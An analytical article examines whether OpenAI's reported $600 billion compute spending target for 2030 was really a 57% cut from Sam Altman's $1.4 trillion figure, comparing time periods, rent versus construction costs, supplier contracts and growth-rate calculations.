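OpenAI rented more computing capacity in 2025, which lowered its margin, but it may also have moved some chips from training to inference. It had expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year, and Epoch AI's figure for research compute is $8.3 billion. This is weak evidence of a move, since Microsoft's research charges were higher than either figure.

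Some capacity is harder to switch between training and inference. A large training run needs many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, usually at one site, while inference can be spread over smaller sites. Some chips are also much better at one task than the other. In its February 2026 agreement with Nvidia, OpenAI set aside 3 of the 5 gigawatts for inference, nearly the reverse of the split in its spending forecast. Other sites may be mostly for training, or OpenAI may not intend to use the equipment for the same task throughout its life.

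Chips that can be used for either training or inference help OpenAI only if it has a profitable use for them. If customer demand is low, OpenAI can move chips from serving customers to research, but it still pays the same rent. Cutting research saves money only on capacity that OpenAI can return under its contracts or has not yet ordered. Most of the training budget falls in 2028 and later, so how much OpenAI can cut it depends on how much of that capacity it has already agreed to buy.

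## Whether $600 billion was a cut

The February target was 43% of Altman's $1.4 trillion, and some journalists concluded that OpenAI had cut its plans by 57%. That would be right only if both totals covered the same spending over the same period. OpenAI could instead have been describing the same plans over fewer years, or it could have switched from quoting the cost of everything its partners would build to quoting only what OpenAI itself would pay.

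### The three readings

Fintool's *OpenAI Slashes Compute Target to $600B, Down From $1.4 Trillion* (2026), published on the day of the first reports, called the target "a 57% reduction". Futurism called it "a massive downshift" and an apparent attempt to calm investors. OpenAI had a motive to cut, because it was preparing to list its shares and many investors doubted it could afford its deals. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC in March that OpenAI had realized the market "doesn't necessarily appreciate the reckless approach to growth and spending".

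The second reading is that OpenAI kept its plans and quoted only the spending through 2030. No analyst or journalist seems to have argued this about the February target, but HSBC had already forecast that $792 billion of the same total would fall by the end of 2030. A plan to spend $1.4 trillion by 2033 therefore implied a much smaller number for 2030. Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*, reports that HSBC also expected a $620 billion data-center rental bill but gives no period for it, so its closeness to the February target is weak evidence for this reading.

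The third reading is that OpenAI replaced a total for announced projects with a budget for its own payments. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Infrastructure as Competitive Moat* takes roughly this view. It describes the $1.4 trillion as data-center commitments and the $600 billion as a separate target for compute spending, and says the two are "not the same number". CNBC's March article gives some support to both this reading and the first. It describes OpenAI as retreating from some of its spending plans, but also accepting that it would buy cloud capacity rather than build data centers.

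### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained how the two totals relate, and it did not comment for CNBC's March article. Its wish to tie spending more closely to revenue may explain the lower number, but does not explain what that number excludes.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, came closest to an explanation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, she said the company was prioritizing partnerships to keep its balance sheet lean and that building its own facilities remained a long-term goal, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes. This fits the third reading, because a company that rents spends less in the early years than one that builds. But Digitimes doesn't connect her remarks to either total.

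"Anything at this scale, it's just like so much stuff goes wrong," Altman told a BlackRock infrastructure conference in March. He gave the example of severe weather that had temporarily shut down operations at the Abilene campus.

Nothing OpenAI published that spring indicated a smaller plan. Its 31 March announcement that the funding round had closed named Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google as cloud partners, and Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras and Broadcom as chip partners. The list included every major partner from the 2025 deals. The announcement did not mention the $600 billion or the $1.4 trillion. A month later OpenAI wrote, "Our strategy has not changed," though it added that its financing models and partnerships might change.

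The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the Stargate joint venture for separate deals with Oracle and others. OpenAI responded that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware. Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked* reported that a person involved in the construction called the original $500 billion plan "completely antiquated", but that OpenAI executives said their guiding principle was still to build more compute.

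A memo that OpenAI sent investors in early April is harder to reconcile with a cut. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes OpenAI as "planning 30GW by 2030", and Quartz (2026) gives the same goal, citing Bloomberg and CNBC. Altman's $1.4 trillion was also for about 30 gigawatts, over eight years. So less than two months after the February target became public, OpenAI was telling investors to expect the same capacity, possibly three years sooner.

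The 30 gigawatts were still far from certain. OpenAI had identified just over 8, and Kim's source said the company could see where another 14 would come from, which leaves about 8 unaccounted for. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's industrial computing, called the goal "aspirational" in a Stanford lecture that spring, according to Summify's *Stanford MS&E435 Economics of the AI Supercycle* (2026), a machine-made summary. OpenAI also gave investors the February number to show that it could afford its plans, and the April number to show that it would have far more capacity than Anthropic.

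### How much of $1.4 trillion would fall before 2031

A simple calculation can test the second reading. The figures here are the author's arithmetic, not OpenAI's. Suppose OpenAI spends $1.4 trillion over the eight years from 2026 to 2033, and its spending grows by the same percentage every year. Let *g* be one plus the growth rate, so that 23% growth makes *g* 1.23. If OpenAI spends *a* in 2026, it spends *ag* in 2027, *ag*² in 2028 and so on. The totals are:

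- First five years: *a*(*g*⁵ − 1)/(*g* − 1)
- All eight years: *a*(*g*⁸ − 1)/(*g* − 1)

Dividing the first by the second gives the share that falls before 2031:

share = (*g*⁵ − 1)/(*g*⁸ − 1)

At 23% growth, *g*⁵ is 2.815 and *g*⁸ is 5.239, so the share is 1.815/4.239, or 42.8%. That share of $1.4 trillion is about $600 billion. With no growth, the formula divides zero by zero, but the share is five-eighths.

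The last column of the table shows how much OpenAI would spend by 2033 if it spent $600 billion by the end of 2030.

| Growth per year | Spending in 2026 | Part of $1.4 trillion spent by end of 2030 | Total by 2033 if $600 billion falls by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $175 billion | $875 billion | $0.96 trillion |
| 23% | $76 billion | $600 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 34% | $50 billion | $490 billion | $1.7 trillion |
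| 50% | $28 billion | $375 billion | $2.2 trillion |

The two totals can therefore agree without any cut if spending grows 23% a year. If it grows faster, $600 billion by 2030 implies a larger plan than Altman's. If the February target counts spending from 2025 rather than 2026, about $17 billion of it was already spent, and the growth rate needed for the totals to agree rises only to about 25%.

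OpenAI's actual spending helps narrow the range. The 23% path needs $76 billion in 2026, but Brockman put the year's spending at $50 billion. Starting from $50 billion, OpenAI would need growth of 34% a year to spend a total of $1.4 trillion by 2033. It would spend about $490 billion of that by the end of 2030, which is about $110 billion less than the February target.

To spend $600 billion by the end of 2030 from the same starting point, OpenAI would have to increase its spending by about 45% a year, to $220 billion in 2030. The total by 2033 would be $1.26 trillion if annual spending then stayed at that level, or about $2.05 trillion if it kept growing at 45%. OpenAI would reach Altman's figure by spending an average of $267 billion a year from 2031 to 2033, only about a fifth more than in 2030.

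Past growth is a poor guide to which row of the table is correct. *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (Carroll, 2026) describes a company graphic in which capacity roughly triples each year. If spending also tripled each year, only $52 billion of the $1.4 trillion would be spent before 2031, but OpenAI expects to spend about that much in 2026 alone.

Bernstein's estimate of OpenAI's payments gives a lower total than Altman's. Even if payments stayed at their 2031 peak of $184 billion through 2033, they would add up to about $1.17 trillion. But Bernstein may not have counted every deal, and OpenAI could sign more.

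HSBC's version of the second reading allows for a modest cut. The February target of $600 billion was 24% below the bank's figure of $792 billion for nearly the same period. But HSBC was estimating the cost of OpenAI's deals, and OpenAI's own forecast at the time was only $450 billion.

### Contracts, sites and forecasts

At Altman's price of $46.7 billion per gigawatt, an $800 billion cut would have removed about 17 gigawatts from OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did drop or pause projects in Texas, Norway and Britain, and Bisnow reports that financing challenges were part of the reason the 800-megawatt expansion in Abilene was canceled. The largest apparent reduction was in the Nvidia plans, where 5 gigawatts of agreed capacity replaced a letter of intent for 10.

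If the whole difference between the two Nvidia plans is counted as lost, the total with Abilene is 5.8 gigawatts, or about $270 billion, a third of the supposed cut. The projects in Norway and Britain would add a little, but neither was close to the 11 gigawatts still missing.

OpenAI was also adding capacity. It contracted for 3 gigawatts in the 90 days before its late-April announcement, including 2 from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Larger additions followed in the summer, with the 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*) and the Ohio lease (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). These deals came too late to show what OpenAI intended in February, but a company that had just halved its plans would be unlikely to sign them within six months.

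PitchBook put OpenAI's obligations to seven suppliers at about $1.25 trillion on 28 April 2026. The investor Tunguz had counted $1.15 trillion for the same suppliers in November, and Amazon's $100 billion expansion accounts for the whole increase. PitchBook cites Tunguz as a source and still includes $100 billion for Nvidia, although OpenAI and Nvidia had replaced that deal, so its tally doesn't prove that every agreement survived. Without Nvidia, the total still rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.15 trillion.

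OpenAI's own spending forecast also rose in February, the same month that headlines described a cut. The February target was a third higher than the September 2025 forecast, or 48% higher using the $665 billion figure that The Information reported and Digitimes used.

By July the forecast had reached $750 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, says the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge as companies competed for scarce computing power, though some people worried that OpenAI was investing too much. In September OpenAI still felt it had nowhere near enough compute, according to a New York Times report relayed by 鲍 and 张.

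The chip agreements are better evidence for a cut, because they are hard to fit into $600 billion. Before the Amazon expansion, OpenAI was due to pay its four large cloud suppliers roughly $480 billion to $540 billion by the end of 2030, leaving at most $120 billion for everything else. PitchBook values the AMD and Broadcom agreements at $440 billion. OpenAI could not pay that much by 2030 on top of its cloud contracts and stay within the February target.

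OpenAI may have planned to use many of the chips in data centers it was already renting, or to have other companies buy the chips and rent them to it. It may also have expected a large part of the deliveries after 2030. Broadcom's schedule had become less ambitious. 鲍 and 张 report that Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, in its 2027 fiscal year. The original goal was 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Such a delay would lower spending through 2030 without canceling anything. But OpenAI could also have quietly decided to buy fewer chips, and neither company has published enough about the contract to rule that out.

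OpenAI did partly retreat from owning data centers. According to a report by The Information that CNBC cites, OpenAI had been prepared to develop large parts of Stargate itself and to own some campuses or lease them directly. It changed course after it had construction problems and struggled to get backing from lenders. In March 2026 it owned no data centers, and people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it might not own any for the foreseeable future. Four months later, OpenAI announced that it would lead the development of the Georgia site.

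### Building costs and rent

The third reading depends on the difference between the cost of building a data center and the rent OpenAI pays for it. Suppose a one-gigawatt site opens at the start of 2030. At Altman's price, building and equipping it adds $46.7 billion to total construction costs through 2030, most of which somebody has to pay before the site opens. A budget of OpenAI's payments over the same period would include only one year of rent, or $13.3 billion at Oracle's average rate.

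The same method gives a rough cost for the whole 30 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so reaching 30 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 74% a year. Averaging the capacity at the start and end of each year gives the amount OpenAI would have to rent:

| Year | Average capacity | Rent at $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.6 GW | $35 billion |
| 2027 | 4.5 GW | $60 billion |
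| 2028 | 7.8 GW | $105 billion |
| 2029 | 13.6 GW | $181 billion |
| 2030 | 23.6 GW | $315 billion |
| Total | 52 gigawatt-years | About $700 billion |

Building 30 gigawatts would cost $1.4 trillion at Altman's price, or $2.1 trillion at the $70 billion per gigawatt Katti gave in the Stanford lecture. Renting that capacity as it opened would cost about $700 billion through 2030. The February target of $600 billion would cover the rent if it averaged $11.5 billion per gigawatt-year, between the $6.25 billion implied by Amazon's expansion and Oracle's $13.3 billion. The $1.4 trillion could therefore be the cost of building the same data centers that OpenAI would rent for $600 billion through 2030.

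For 2030 itself, however, the forecasts behind the $665 billion total imply roughly $190 billion of compute spending, well short of the $315 billion needed to rent the planned 23.6 gigawatts at Oracle's rate. At that rate, $190 billion would pay for an average of only 14 gigawatts. It would cover all 23.6 only if rent fell to about $8 billion per gigawatt-year. The $315 billion rent bill would also exceed the $280 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2030 in February.

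OpenAI may expect much cheaper capacity, especially if it uses more of its own chips. It could also open most of the new sites at the very end of 2030, or miss the goal. A faster start would make the problem worse, and Quartz reports that OpenAI expected capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year of the April memo. The path in the table reaches only about 6 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

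The third reading also assumes that the $600 billion is mostly rent. News reports are inconsistent about this, and an article on Webull describes it as a plan to invest in "data centers and chips". If OpenAI meant to buy those assets itself, the February target would be partly a construction budget and more like Altman's total. But Reuters' phrase "total compute spend" and OpenAI's lack of its own data centers at the time both suggest that it did not.

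### The four premises of the "57% cut"

The calculation behind the headline is 1 − 600/1,400 = 57%. It measures a cut only if the two totals match in four respects.

| Premise | $1.4 trillion | $600 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period | Eight years, to about 2033 | Through 2030 | Fails |
| Same scope | Apparently the cost of building and equipping 30 gigawatts | Compute spend, probably mostly rent | Probably fails |
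| Same payer | OpenAI, its suppliers or both | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Same degree of obligation | Contracts mixed with looser plans | A forecast | Fails |

Comparing the two totals over the same period reduces the cut from 57% to 31%, if OpenAI had planned to spend the same amount every year. In that case, $875 billion of the $1.4 trillion would have fallen before 2031. The cut would be larger only if OpenAI had planned for its spending to shrink over time. Futurism mistakenly wrote that the $1.4 trillion also ran "through 2030", which made the two periods appear to match.

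The evidence about what Altman had counted is strong but indirect, because it comes mainly from his price per gigawatt rather than from an itemized list.

It is harder to tell who would pay the $1.4 trillion. Suppliers finance many of the sites, but HSBC forecasts that OpenAI itself will pay the same amount. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia has also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations at the Ohio campus if OpenAI defaults, down from the $250 billion it had considered.

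A lower forecast cannot by itself release OpenAI from a contract. At the end of March, five weeks after the supposed cut, OpenAI still had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, although some of those payments are due after 2030.

OpenAI could still have made a smaller cut that the public totals don't reveal. Its last known forecast before February was the $450 billion from September 2025. It then signed contracts worth $288 billion with Microsoft and Amazon, so by the end of the year it may have expected to spend more than $600 billion through 2030. If so, the February target was a cut, but its size should be measured from that unpublished forecast, not from the $1.4 trillion.
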